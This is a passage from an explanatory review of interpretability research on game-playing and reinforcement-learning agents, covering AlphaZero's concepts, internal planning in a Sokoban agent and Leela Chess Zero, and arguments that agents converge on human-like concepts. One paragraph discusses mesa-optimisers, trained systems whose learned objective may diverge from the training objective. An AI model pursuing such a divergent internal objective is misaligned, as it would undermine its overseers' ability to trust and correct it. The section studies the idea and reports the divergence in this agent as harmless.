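### New concepts, or old ones used differently

The scores also don't show what kind of knowledge the players gained. AlphaZero might have concepts that human players lack, or it might have much the same concepts but apply them in positions where people wouldn't think to. Schut and colleagues count both as superhuman knowledge, and include in M − H both entirely new concepts and new connections between existing ones. Finding knowledge in M − H therefore doesn't settle which kind it is.

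Schut and colleagues lean towards the view that the concepts are familiar ones. They suggest that people develop expectations about which concepts matter in which positions, while AlphaZero formed its expectations independently. For example, a person who sees an exposed king thinks of attacking and hardly considers retreating the queen. The players' comments fit this explanation, since the players could describe AlphaZero's plans in ordinary chess terms after seeing them. Schut and colleagues also built a graph of how their concepts relate to human ones, and found that the concept behind the bishop move was positively linked to White's space, which is on Stockfish's list.

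The history of chess openings lends this some support. McGrath and colleagues measured variety in first moves in bits, where 20 equally likely moves give 4.32 bits. Recorded human games from before 1800 had 0.33 bits, because almost everyone advanced the king's pawn, and the figure rose to 1.87 by the end of the twentieth century. AlphaZero's variety started at 4.32 bits and fell to an average of 2.86. People gradually discovered that moves they had neglected were good, whereas AlphaZero began by trying everything. McGrath and colleagues caution that the reason for the difference is unclear, and that the human records mostly cover fairly expert players while AlphaZero's include its games as a beginner.

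AlphaZero has habits too. In the Ruy Lopez, a well-known opening, Black has two main replies that many experts consider equally good. After one training run, the network gave the first a probability of 92.8 per cent, and after another only 5.5 per cent. Each run settled on a firm preference with little apparent basis in the game. Some of AlphaZero's surprising moves may therefore reflect habits that differ from human ones, rather than deeper knowledge.

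One can also argue that the discoveries are new concepts. Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't obvious what the prototypes of the bishop concept have in common, even though one direction in the network connects them. Each move can be explained separately in familiar terms, but that doesn't explain why the moves belong together. Any verbal description will also make a concept sound familiar, because the words already have meanings.

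Chess players already treat some combinations of simpler ideas as concepts. A fork is a single piece attacking two others at once, which anyone who knows what an attack is can understand. Players still name it and teach it separately because it comes up often and recognising it helps them win. If AlphaZero's long regroupings are similar, they are new concepts made from old ones. The test is then whether each direction identifies a recurring pattern that helps a player choose moves. There is fairly good evidence of this for the student networks, but the evidence for people is limited to a handful of puzzles per concept.

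### New words for machine concepts

Schut and colleagues suggest that a novel concept may need a new term. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim proposed more broadly in 2025 that people should coin new words for machine concepts. Been Kim also worked on both AlphaZero studies.

The queen retreat illustrates why existing words may not be enough. "Manoeuvres that span the board" describes AlphaZero's plan, but it also describes many bad ones. A new word could avoid this problem if people learned it from examples, as children learn "dog", and the prototypes could serve as those examples. Researchers could also use the direction in the network to check whether a new position fits the word, something they cannot do for most human chess terms.

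Coining a word for one of AlphaZero's concepts would not by itself show that people had understood it. Two players could study the same four puzzles, adopt the same name for what they had learned, and still apply it to different positions. Researchers could check for this by asking players to sort new positions by whether the word applies, then comparing their answers with the network's. The grandmasters only chose moves, and a player can find the right move for a different reason from AlphaZero's.

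## Plans found inside game-playing networks

AlphaZero plans because its programmers wrote a tree search for it. Many other agents, called model-free, have neither a search procedure nor a separate world model. Their network takes in the current situation and outputs an action. Some still behave as if they plan. For example, they do well at puzzles where hasty moves lead to failure, and they solve more puzzles when they have extra time before the first move. An internal plan could explain this, but so could a large collection of rules of thumb.

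Bush and colleagues looked for a plan inside one of these agents, so they first had to decide what would count as finding one. They treat a plan as a sequence of possible future actions, and hold that an agent plans if it meets three conditions:

- It forms plans.
- It evaluates them by predicting their consequences.
- The plans influence what it does.

Definitions of planning usually also require an explicit world model, which would exclude model-free agents by definition. Bush and colleagues require only that the agent predict consequences in some way. A robot vacuum cleaner would meet the first condition if its activations represented a route to the far corner before it set off. It would meet the second if it dropped that route because it predicted that its battery would run out, and the third if an experimenter could change where it drove by changing the represented route.

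### Sokoban and its agent

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player walks around a small grid and pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player cannot pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there and may make the level impossible. A good player therefore works out which box should go to which target before pushing anything.

The agent is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC, which Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It has three layers, and each layer's memory has the same layout as the board, with 32 activations for each of the 64 squares. A layer updates the activations at a square mainly from those at the same square and its neighbours. All three layers run three times before each move, in passes called ticks, and the memory carries over to the next move. Bush and colleagues trained the agent by reinforcement learning on 250 million moves. Nothing in the design requires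 the agent to simulate a move before making it, yet DRC agents have outperformed MuZero at Sokoban, even though MuZero searches with a learned world model.

Bush and colleagues guessed that such an agent would plan square by square. They defined two concepts, each of which gives every square one of five labels: up, down, left, right or never.

- Agent approach direction is the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square.
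- Box push direction is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square.

Suppose the agent is about to push a box three squares to the right, onto a target. The box's square and the next two squares have the box push label "right", and the target has the label "never". After the first push, the label of the box's original square also changes to "never", unless another box will pass through it later.

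These labels describe the agent's future behaviour, so nobody can assign them until the level is over. The researchers ran the agent on 3,000 levels, labelled the squares afterwards, and trained linear probes to predict the labels from the activations at the time. Each probe used only the 32 activations belonging to one square. They scored each label with F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

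For the label "up", precision is the share of the probe's "up" predictions that are correct, and recall is the share of true "up" squares that the probe labels "up". They then averaged the F1 scores for the five labels.

In the second layer, the probes averaged about 0.93 for box pushes and 0.86 for the agent's approach. Probes on the raw contents of the same square scored only 0.25 and 0.23. That baseline is weak because one square contains no information about its neighbours, whereas the network has already combined information from other squares. When Bush and colleagues gave the probes a three-by-three patch of squares, the baseline for box pushes rose to 0.52, but the probe on the network's activations reached 0.95.

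### Watching a plan form

Drawn as arrows on the board, the decoded labels tend to form paths from boxes to targets. The arrows often form a complete solution within the first few moves. They also contain mistakes, more often in the agent's walking than in the box pushes, but most of these disappear later.

The arrows appear gradually. Several paths grow at once, some forward from a box and others backward from a target. Computer scientists call this bidirectional search.

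The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans comes from individual examples. In one level, the decoded plan sends a box down a short corridor to a target. The box would block the corridor, so the agent could not get behind it to push it the rest of the way and could not reach another box. Over the next few ticks, a longer path replaces the one through the corridor. In another level, the plan sends two boxes to the same target, which is the only target one of them can reach. The path of the other box then switches to a free target. Bush and colleagues designed these levels to make such changes easy to see. The examples show that a better plan replaced a bad one, but not how the network detected the problem.

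Bush and colleagues also made the agent stand still for the first five moves of 1,000 levels, which gave it 15 extra ticks. Over those ticks, the decoded plan came to match the agent's later behaviour more closely. This could mean only that the agent was settling on a course of action, good or bad, but other evidence suggests that the plans themselves got better. Among copies of the agent saved during the first 50 million moves of training, those whose activations represented the two concepts more clearly also tended to solve more additional levels when given the five-move pause.

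### Changing the plan

To test the third condition, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. In some, the agent had to walk to the part of the board that held the boxes. In others, it had to push one box to a target. They made 25 levels of each type, then rotated and reflected them to get 200 of each. Without intervention, the agent takes the short route.

The intervention adds a probe's weights for a label to the activations at a chosen square, as in the earlier example of the robot and the doorway. Bush and colleagues added the weights for "never" along the short route, and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted the intervention as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the test with random vectors of similar size.

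| Layer changed | Agent's route: probe direction | Agent's route: random direction | Box's route: probe direction | Box's route: random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random directions worked surprisingly often, probably because each level had only two sensible routes, so almost anything that steered the agent away from the shorter route could send it along the other. Their success rate also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 37.9 percentage points across five random probes for the agent's route in the third layer. The clearest result is therefore for the box's route in the third layer, where random directions almost never worked and the probe's directions worked four times out of five.

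### How the network builds a path

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, explained how the network's weights produce a plan. They studied another DRC agent with the same three layers and three ticks, and inspected all 96 of its channels. Each layer has 32 activations at every square of the board, and a channel is one of these activations across all the squares, so it works like a map of the board.

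Taufeeque and colleagues classify 59 of the 96 channels as path channels. In 20 of these, a high value on a square means that the agent will push a box from there in a particular direction. In another 10, it means that the agent itself will step from there in a particular direction, and the other 29 combine several directions. Of the 37 remaining channels, 16 mark objects such as targets or hold the agent's next action, and 21 had no pattern that the researchers could name.

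Erasing what the path channels had stored from the previous moment lowered the agent's solve rate by 57.6 per cent. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5 per cent. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3 per cent, so the number of channels does not explain the difference.

The network builds paths with kernels, which are small grids of weights that let the activations on one square affect nearby squares. Some kernels detect boxes and targets and start a path beside them. Others extend a path in a straight line, forward from a box or backward from a target. A third set turns the path by passing activation from the channel for one direction to the channel for another. The weights for going straight are larger than those for turning, so a path turns mainly when it can't continue straight.

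In a simplified example with invented numbers, five squares lie in a walled row, with a box on square 1 and a target on square 5. The agent needs to push the box right from squares 1, 2, 3 and 4. The channel for pushing right starts with a value of 1 on square 1, because the box is there, and on square 4, because a push from there reaches the target. At each update, each square's value rises by half the value of each neighbour, up to a maximum of 1.

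| | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 | Square 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| After one update | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| After two updates | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The two halves of the path have met in the middle. The same rule would also extend the path onto square 5, but the target prevents this by adding a negative value there.

Now suppose that square 4 is a wall and the target is below the row. The path has already given squares 1 and 2 a value of 1, but a push from square 3 would hit the wall, so the wall holds square 3 at −3. Under the same rule, square 2 falls from 1 to 0, then to −1 and −2. The box's square stays at 1 for two updates, then falls to 0.5 and −0.5, as the negative value spreads back along the path and cancels the path's first push.

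If the channel for pushing down has a value of 0.6 on the box's square, then after the third update it overtakes the channel for pushing right. In the real network, additional weights make the channels for different directions suppress each other, so soon only the strongest one stays active. Taufeeque and colleagues removed these weights in a level with two equally good routes, and both routes stayed active.

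This mechanism provides the missing evidence for the second condition. The kernels contain part of a world model, since they encode where a push will move a box and that a wall will stop it. The negative values then remove plans that these predictions rule out. An agent with a model-free design can therefore still learn a partial world model.

If the kernels build paths, strengthening them should help the agent hold longer paths. Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the relevant weights by 1.4, and the agent solved a level on a 40-by-40 board, even though it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards. They also found path-building kernels in four other networks they trained independently.

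The method differs somewhat from textbook ones. Long paths do not have weaker activations, even though the agent lost 0.1 points for every step during training. The agent usually takes the shorter route because the two ends of that route meet sooner. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make the agent take the longer of two paths.

They argue that the agent is a mesa-optimiser, a term that AI safety researchers coined in 2019 for a trained system that pursues an objective through its own internal reasoning. The worry is that the learned objective might differ from the training objective. The values this agent uses to choose between paths do differ, because they leave out the penalty for each step, but the difference is harmless. Whether the term fits depends on whether a tendency to strengthen paths that reach targets counts as an objective. The network contains nothing like a statement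 of its goal that a researcher could read separately from the mechanism that builds the paths.

### Looking ahead in chess

Chess is a harder case than Sokoban, which has simple rules and no opponent. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. Leela normally combines a network with a tree search, as AlphaZero does, but they examined the network alone. Without search, the network still has a rating above 2,600 on the chess site Lichess.

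Unlike an ordinary reinforcement learning agent, the network learned through supervised learning to match the results of searches by an earlier version of Leela. It had no planning procedure of its own, but it was copying the output of one, which may have made look-ahead especially useful to learn.

Jenner and colleagues began with 900,000 puzzles that each have one winning move. They removed those that a weaker network could solve, since simple rules of thumb might be enough to solve them, and kept only those that Leela solved, which left about 22,500. In one, White gives up a knight on g6, Black's pawn has to take it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. The researchers count each side's turn as a move, so the rook move is the third.

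Leela's network keeps a separate set of activations for each square of the board. For every puzzle, Jenner and colleagues made a slightly different position in which the winning move no longer worked so well. They then copied the activations for one square from the altered position into the original and measured the change in log odds:

log odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct first move. In a middle layer, replacing the activations on the square of the third move lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability of 50 per cent down to 13. Apart from the first move's square and the altered square, the most influential of the remaining squares in each puzzle lowered them by only 0.55 on average. In the example, the network's choice of the knight move depended heavily on information stored at h4, where the rook would land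 later.

Jenner and colleagues also studied the network's attention heads, which move information between positions, here the squares of the board. They found that one head often carries information from the third move's square to the first move's square. When they set the number that controls this transfer to zero, one of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network, the log odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe also identified the third move with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent for a probe on a random network.

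These results support the first and third conditions, at least in difficult tactical positions. They provide less evidence about the second, because Jenner and colleagues followed only the best line of play in each puzzle and did not test whether the network compares it with others. The effects were also weaker when the opponent's reply landed on a different square from the first move than when it landed on the same square, as in a recapture.

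*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the work to the fifth and seventh moves, which are the player's third and fourth. Probes were less accurate for more distant moves. For the seventh move, they were only somewhat better than probes on a random network, so seven moves seems to be close to the limit of the network's look-ahead. The attention head that Jenner and colleagues had found also carried information back from these later moves. It responded to similar patterns of squares whether they came early or late in the line, which suggests that the network reuses one method rather than learning a separate one for each distance.

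Cruz then studied 609 puzzles in which the network gave each of two good first moves a probability of around one half. Disrupting the third-move square of one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other, which is some evidence that it compares plans. But Cruz admits that the experiments cannot separate true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. The Sokoban work comes closer to separating them because Taufeeque and colleagues explained how the weights extend a path and reject it. Nobody has yet given a comparable account of Leela.

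### When the network finds the answer and plays something else

A network can look ahead correctly and still not play the move it finds. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) fed the activations of Leela's earlier layers directly into its output stage to see which move it would choose if it stopped there. In many puzzles, it would have chosen the winning move at an earlier layer, but its final choice was a different move.

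They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles" and repeated the tests of Jenner and colleagues. The square of the third move still had an unusually large effect, and probes identified the move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent in solved puzzles. In 97 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, the network's value estimate was higher after the correct move than after the move it chose.

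Most of the correct moves were checks or captures, and 87.3 per cent of the puzzles involved a sacrifice. The network usually played a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that it had learned to prefer safe play, which works well in most positions but not in these. Using Stockfish's formulas for king safety and threats, they found that the later layers put more weight on safety than the earlier ones.

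They then changed the activations near the end of the network so that the opponent's threats had less influence on its choice of move. With this change, the network solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. On a separate set of 10,000 ordinary puzzles, it gained 519 solutions and lost 129. The gains included about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so the change did more than recover answers already present in earlier layers. Because puzzles tend to reward aggression, a more aggressive network would do better on them anyway. The experiment is good evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the mistakes, but it does not show how much of the 71.7 per cent comes from restoring the results of look-ahead.

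Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that produces Leela's training data on the forgotten puzzles. On average, the search gave the correct move 93.1 per cent of its visits. Training on these positions would therefore have rewarded the solution, so the training target did not cause the forgetting.

Forgotten puzzles complicate the third condition. Cutting the link from the third move's square still lowered the probability of the correct move, so the look-ahead influenced the network, but less than the preference for safety did. A researcher could therefore correctly identify a plan in an agent's activations and still mispredict the agent's next action.

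### Cars that notice too late

There is less evidence from outside games. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined three simulated driving systems. One learned to copy recorded human driving, and another, called SMART, learned to imitate the movements of several vehicles at once. Only the third, which learned by reinforcement learning in a simulator, is a reinforcement learning agent in the usual sense.

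Jeon and colleagues trained linear probes to predict where the car and the vehicles around it would be one to four seconds later, on a grid of 12.5-metre squares. For nearby vehicles, the probes did better on the networks' activations than on the raw input. However, the first two systems represented the dangerous vehicle strongly only in the last ten steps (one second) before a collision. Collisions were rare for the system trained by reinforcement learning, so the evidence about it comes from far fewer cases.

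The researchers also changed a network's representation of where another vehicle would go, for instance so that the vehicle would enter the car's path, and checked whether the decoded plan for the car changed. It did in 36 of 59 cases for the first system, 37 of 58 for the one trained by reinforcement learning and 40 of 64 for SMART. The systems' plans seem to depend on their predictions about other vehicles, as the second condition requires. But the researchers used a probe to read the plan in each case, so they measured only the effect of one internal representation on another. This is weaker evidence than the Sokoban experiments, in which the agent took the other route.

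### The agent's concepts or the researchers'

Bush and colleagues chose their two concepts before examining the network, so the agent might have used different concepts that overlapped with these. Taufeeque and colleagues provide a partial check because they started from the network's channels and asked what each one did. They found the same basic elements (squares, boxes and four directions), as well as a distinction that Bush and colleagues had not made, between pushes in about the next ten moves and later pushes.

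The difference matters when two boxes will pass through the same square. Suppose the agent will push the first box right and, much later, the second one down. The original concept, box push direction, labels the square "right" because it covers only the next push. That label is accurate but leaves out the later part of the plan, which the network can already store in a long-term channel. The network transfers this information to a short-term channel once the first box has gone.

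Taufeeque and colleagues also compared how often the channels and the earlier kind of probe could change the agent's next action. For box movements, the channels succeeded 86.3 per cent of the time and the probes 82.5, so the researchers' concept came close to what the network uses. For the agent's own movements, the figures were 53.2 and 20.7 per cent. Both are low partly because these channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the test included moments when it was. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute the gap between channels and probes to the probes relying on other channels that correlate with the plan but don't drive it.

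The design of the networks helps to explain why their plans are easy to recognize. The Sokoban agent's memory has a place for every square, and the agent can move in only four directions, so its plans were likely to look like arrows on a board. Leela's network is also divided into squares. Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in a different kind of network and preliminary evidence in a version of Pac-Man, but they say nobody has shown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. A network without a built-in map might store an equally good plan in a form that these probes would miss.

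The Sokoban agent uses no words, but its plans include steps a person can understand, such as "push this box right". Its planning method is less like a person's, since it extends many paths at once and lets them compete. Bush and colleagues could recognise this as bidirectional search only because computer scientists had already invented a similar method.

One way to test whether the concepts reflect the agent or its investigators is to have other investigators study the same agent. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave the Sokoban agent to a team of six AI research agents, built on models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and asked whether it formed internal plans and how these guided its behaviour. The research agents had no internet access, and Du and Chung did not give them the findings of the original paper, which Chung had co-written.

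Du and Chung divided those findings into 11 parts. Over three runs, the AI agents recovered an average of 8.33 parts, or 75.8 per cent. They usually found the game-playing agent's representations of future actions or states, but were less successful at changing these representations to control its behaviour. They never discovered that it plans both forward from the start and backward from the goal. Two other AI research systems recovered between 6.1 and 19.2 per cent of the findings, largely because they chose unsuitable things to probe for at the start.

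The models came out in 2026, a year after the original paper, so their training data may have included it. Recall seems unlikely to explain the result, since the other systems used some of the same models and did badly, and even the successful team missed one of the paper's most memorable findings. A shared way of thinking is harder to rule out, because all these models learned from human writing and may look for the same kinds of concept that a human researcher would.

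The scoring counted only agreement with the original paper, so it could not show whether the AI agents had found anything else of value. Du and Chung therefore asked one of that paper's authors to rate 24 research proposals from the AI agents that went beyond its findings. The author gave three-quarters of them one or two points out of five, and commented that they concentrated on minor details. This assessment may well be right, but the author had already decided which concepts explain the game-playing agent, which may have influenced the ratings.

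## Arguments that agents must learn concepts people would recognise

The Sokoban agent's plans were easy to read partly because its designers gave its memory the same layout as the board. Several researchers have argued that recognisable concepts should be common even in agents without such a design, because the world or the training task more or less forces a capable agent to learn them.

The arguments support different conclusions. Two robot vacuum cleaners have the same information about a flat if each could calculate its distance from the dock, and they have the same concepts if both divide the flat into rooms and doorways. Even if they share those concepts, a person might not be able to read them from the robots' activations, because a robot could track rooms in a code that nobody has worked out.

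### Competent agents contain a world model

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that an agent must have learned to predict its environment if it can achieve a wide enough range of goals. By a world model they mean an estimate of the transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. Their proof makes four main assumptions:

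- The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. Every state can lead to every other, and the probabilities never change.
- The agent always sees the current state and never acts at random.
- It accepts goals with up to n sub-goals in sequence, such as "clean the kitchen, then return to the dock", as well as either-or goals.
- For each goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. If a perfect agent would succeed 80 per cent of the time and δ is 0.1, this agent must succeed at least 72 per cent of the time.

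Anyone who can give the agent goals and watch its choices can then calculate an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P, with an error of at most:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If P is 0.7 and δ is 0.1, the estimate is within 0.07 of the true value for goals with 100 sub-goals and within 0.007 for goals with 10,000.

The method is to offer the agent a bet. Suppose the robot has to cross a raised sill to leave the kitchen and gets over it 70 per cent of the time. A researcher gives it the goal of turning left or right and then trying the sill ten times. If it turns left, it must get over at most r times to meet the goal, and if it turns right, it must get over more than r times. When r is 6, turning left gives a 35 per cent chance of meeting the goal, so a perfect agent turns right. When r is 7, that chance is 62 per cent, so the agent turns left. From this switch, the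 researcher can infer that the robot's probability of getting over the sill on each attempt is between about 0.65 and 0.74. More attempts would narrow the range.

An agent that only has to get its next step right is an exception. It needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely, and Richens and colleagues proved that its policy is not enough to work out useful limits on the probabilities. They also tested agents in a simulated environment with 20 states and five actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the fourth assumption, but the average error of the extracted models was still low and fell as the agents mastered longer goals.

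The theorem's main weakness as an argument about concepts is that the researcher supplies the states. The proof would work just as well if someone replaced every state's name with a code, so it cannot show that an agent must learn "in the kitchen" rather than a description that no person would use.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, makes this weakness easier to see by extending the theorem to agents that act at random and see only part of the state, provided δ is below one half. The result holds even for an agent that sees nothing. Such an agent can choose the better side of the bet and then wander at random, because with unlimited time it will eventually make all its attempts. It must know the probability to choose well, but only because the goal refers to the true states. Cifuentes points out that if goals referred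 to the agent's observations instead, an agent could be optimal without knowing the underlying world. Whoever writes the goals therefore determines the terms of the extracted model.

Richens and colleagues point out that the policy depends on the activations, so the information in this model must be somewhere in the network. They do not claim that the agent plans with the model, or that the theorem settles what the agent knows. Even when people can't read the network, the method could give them a table of predictions in their own terms. For 20 states and five actions, the table has 2,000 entries, but a table for chess would be impossibly large. The theorem doesn't cover AlphaZero in any case, because AlphaZero's only goal is to win.

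Newer theorems are more directly about what an agent must store. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) shows that good average performance in a partly hidden environment requires memory and predictive states. The predictive states resemble the lists of predictions that Littman and colleagues proposed, and such predictions need not have names. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) covers agents that have to infer the structure of their environment, which are closer to agents that have to find their own concepts.

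### Information that stays relevant at a distance

The alignment researcher John Wentworth has proposed a reason why agents might divide the world up as people do. His natural abstraction hypothesis can be set out as three premises:

1. Most details of a thing stop mattering a short distance away in space or time, while a few quantities continue to matter.
2. An agent with limited memory that has to predict or influence distant things will keep track of those quantities.
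3. Most human concepts for ordinary things refer to them as well.

If all three are true, capable agents and people should share many concepts.

Suppose the robot vacuum cleaner wanders at random, covering a room in a few minutes but finding the doorway only every few hours. Its exact position at noon is almost no help in predicting its exact position at 12:30, but it is probably still in the same room. *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* describes distance in terms of nested boundaries, known as Markov blankets. Each boundary carries all the information that passes between its inside and its outside, and in the robot's case each minute is another boundary.

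*Natural Latents* (2025), which Wentworth wrote with David Lorell, makes the idea precise. Let X₁ be the robot's position at noon, X₂ its position at 12:30 and R the room. R is a natural latent if it meets two conditions, at least approximately:

P(X₁, X₂ | R) = P(X₁ | R) × P(X₂ | R)

R can be worked out from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone

The first condition means that once the room is known, one position gives no further information about the other.

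Variables that meet both conditions can be translated into each other. Suppose one robot tracks a variable A that meets the first condition, so the two positions are independent once A is known. Another robot tracks a variable B that meets the second, so either position alone reveals B. If B could still vary once A was known, the positions would be dependent, because both would reveal its value. A must therefore determine B. If both variables meet both conditions, B also determines A by the same argument.

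The argument gives a reason why an agent in the four-room experiment by Sutton, Precup and Singh might have found the rooms for itself.

The second premise is the weakest. *Natural Latents* presents it as something "we should intuitively expect", but training an agent for reward does not encourage it to track a quantity that doesn't affect its reward. The colour of a room's walls is visible from every part of the room and lasts for years, but knowing it does not help an agent collect dust. Other tasks depend on details with lasting effects, as in chess, where moving one pawn by one square can decide the game 30 moves later. The argument is therefore more convincing for rooms and furniture than for strategy. The third premise also fits "room" much better than "promise".

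Even a shared concept may be unreadable, because the proof shows that A determines B, but not that anyone could easily work out how. *Natural Latents* says that the translation is possible in principle, but that agents must still do the hard work of finding out which words refer to what.

### Convergence between networks

If reality leads all learners to the same concepts, separately trained networks should develop similar representations. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), by Minyoung Huh and colleagues, argues that they do. It assumes that images and text are both products of the same reality, and that larger networks trained on more varied data and tasks get closer to a statistical model of that reality. Their representations should therefore converge, whatever kind of data they learned from.

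The main evidence comes from comparing which items different networks represent as similar. Researchers give a set of pictures to a vision network and their captions to a language model, then find each item's nearest neighbours in each network, meaning the items with the most similar activations. If two of the vision network's five nearest neighbours for a photograph of a kitchen are also among the language model's five, the overlap for that item is 0.4. Overlap tends to rise as the networks become larger and more capable.

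Four later papers disagree about how much this shows:

- *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) re-examined the evidence and proposed a narrower "Aristotelian" view, in which networks converge only on which items are close neighbours. After a correction for misleadingly high scores, neighbour overlap still grew with network size, but a measure that compares the whole arrangement of items largely stopped growing.
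- Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the correction itself may have removed that growth, because of how it treats the best score across many layers. They consider convergence of the whole arrangement an open question.
- *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) found that networks increasingly agree about relations between items, including across the whole set, but that the trend weakens when the test also requires them to agree about distances. Two networks might both place a kitchen closer to a dining room than to a beach, for example, and disagree about how much closer.
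- *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "overwhelming" but says that researchers have no agreed account of what the networks are converging towards.

Some convergence therefore seems well established. But the networks learned from pictures that people took and captions that people wrote, so they may be converging on a human record of the world rather than on the world itself. An agent that learned only from its own experience, as Silver and Sutton propose, would not have that record.

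Very little of this research concerns reinforcement learning agents. The closest work is *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026), which studies networks that predict the results of actions and describes this extension of the hypothesis as "largely unexplored". Such a network can be part of an agent, but it is trained to predict rather than to earn reward. The evidence from AlphaZero is mixed, since its two training runs gave similar probing results but opposite preferences in the Ruy Lopez.

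Game-playing agents may also be unlikely to converge with other networks because they are so specialised. Huh and colleagues expected that energy limits could make specialised systems diverge, according to *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024). That paper instead argues from a theorem that the variety of tasks is what matters. If the tasks together cover the underlying structure of the data, networks can converge even when energy is limited. An agent that only plays chess has one task, so neither account gives much reason to expect it to converge with networks that do other things.

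Convergence also doesn't make networks readable. Two networks could agree perfectly about which chess positions are similar, for reasons that no player could state.

### Varied training and readable features

In *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), Jacob Hilton and colleagues propose the diversity hypothesis, which holds that features people can interpret tend to appear if and only if training is varied enough. Their evidence comes from a reinforcement learning agent. They reason that an agent trained on a few situations can memorise them, while one trained on many has to learn features that work in new situations. They also reason that people can usually interpret only features that are this general.

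Hilton and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game with randomly generated levels in which a character runs and jumps past buzzsaws and enemies to reach a coin. In the third of the network's five main layers, they found features that responded to coins, buzzsaws, enemies and other objects. They then edited the network's weights to blind it to buzzsaws. The edited agent failed 12.76 per cent of levels by hitting a buzzsaw, up from 0.37 per cent, while failures from other causes barely changed. When they instead made the buzzsaws invisible to the unedited agent, the figure was 32.2 per cent, so the edited network must have had other ways of detecting them.

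To test the hypothesis, they trained new agents on fixed sets of 100 to 100,000 levels, two for each number of levels. Two researchers then judged what share of eight features in each network they could interpret. The figures below are averages.

| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
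| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

All the agents completed more than 99 per cent of their training levels, so performance on those levels would not have shown the difference. The agents trained on 100 levels seemed to have memorised how long each level lasted, and their features responded to irrelevant background objects.

The judgements were subjective. In one of the 100-level networks, one researcher rated 52.5 per cent of the features as interpretable and the other rated 8.75 per cent. The researchers could sometimes guess how many levels a network had trained on, and they stopped collecting ratings once the trend seemed clear. Hilton and colleagues still call the hypothesis "highly unproven". But these problems with the ratings don't easily explain a rise as large as the one from about 14 to 84 per cent.

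It is less clear that variety leads to human concepts in general. CoinRun's designers built its levels from objects that people recognise and varied their arrangement, so an agent that learned whatever worked in new levels was likely to learn about the objects. Hilton and colleagues found few readable features in the other layers. They attribute this to the game's few visual patterns and rules, which gave the network little variety at those levels of abstraction. When they retrained the agent with randomly generated object images, one of their feature visualisation methods still failed. They concluded that variety may help only where the task requires the agent to deal with it.

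AlphaZero is a harder case for the hypothesis that varied training produces interpretable features. It trained on a vast range of positions from its own games and generalises extremely well, but McGrath and colleagues could not interpret most of the patterns they found in its later layers. A defender could reply that people lack the words for general features of chess at that level. In that case, variety produces general features, but people can interpret them only when they already have a similar concept.

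### Agents and brains playing the same games

Researchers can also compare an agent's activations directly with brain activity. For *Using deep reinforcement learning to reveal how the brain encodes abstract state-space* (2021), Cross, Cockburn and colleagues scanned six people while each played the Atari games Pong, Space Invaders and Enduro, a driving game, for a total of four and a half hours. The researchers showed the same screens to a deep Q-network (DQN), an agent that had learned from reward to estimate the value of each action. They tested how well weighted sums of its activations predicted the signal at each point in the brain.

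The predictions worked in visual areas, movement areas and the posterior parietal cortex, which helps turn what people see into action. For five of the six players, the predictions were better than those from the raw pixels, the players' movements, a DQN trained on another game or a network trained only to compress images.

Pong provides the best evidence of a shared concept, because the positions of the ball and paddles and the velocity of the ball describe the whole game. Cross and colleagues tested whether pairs of screens that differed more in these terms also differed more in the DQN's activations. The correlations were 0.53 and 0.55 in the network's last two hidden layers, compared with 0.06 for the raw pixels. Brain activity showed a similar pattern, and the network features that carried more information about the ball and paddles predicted it better.

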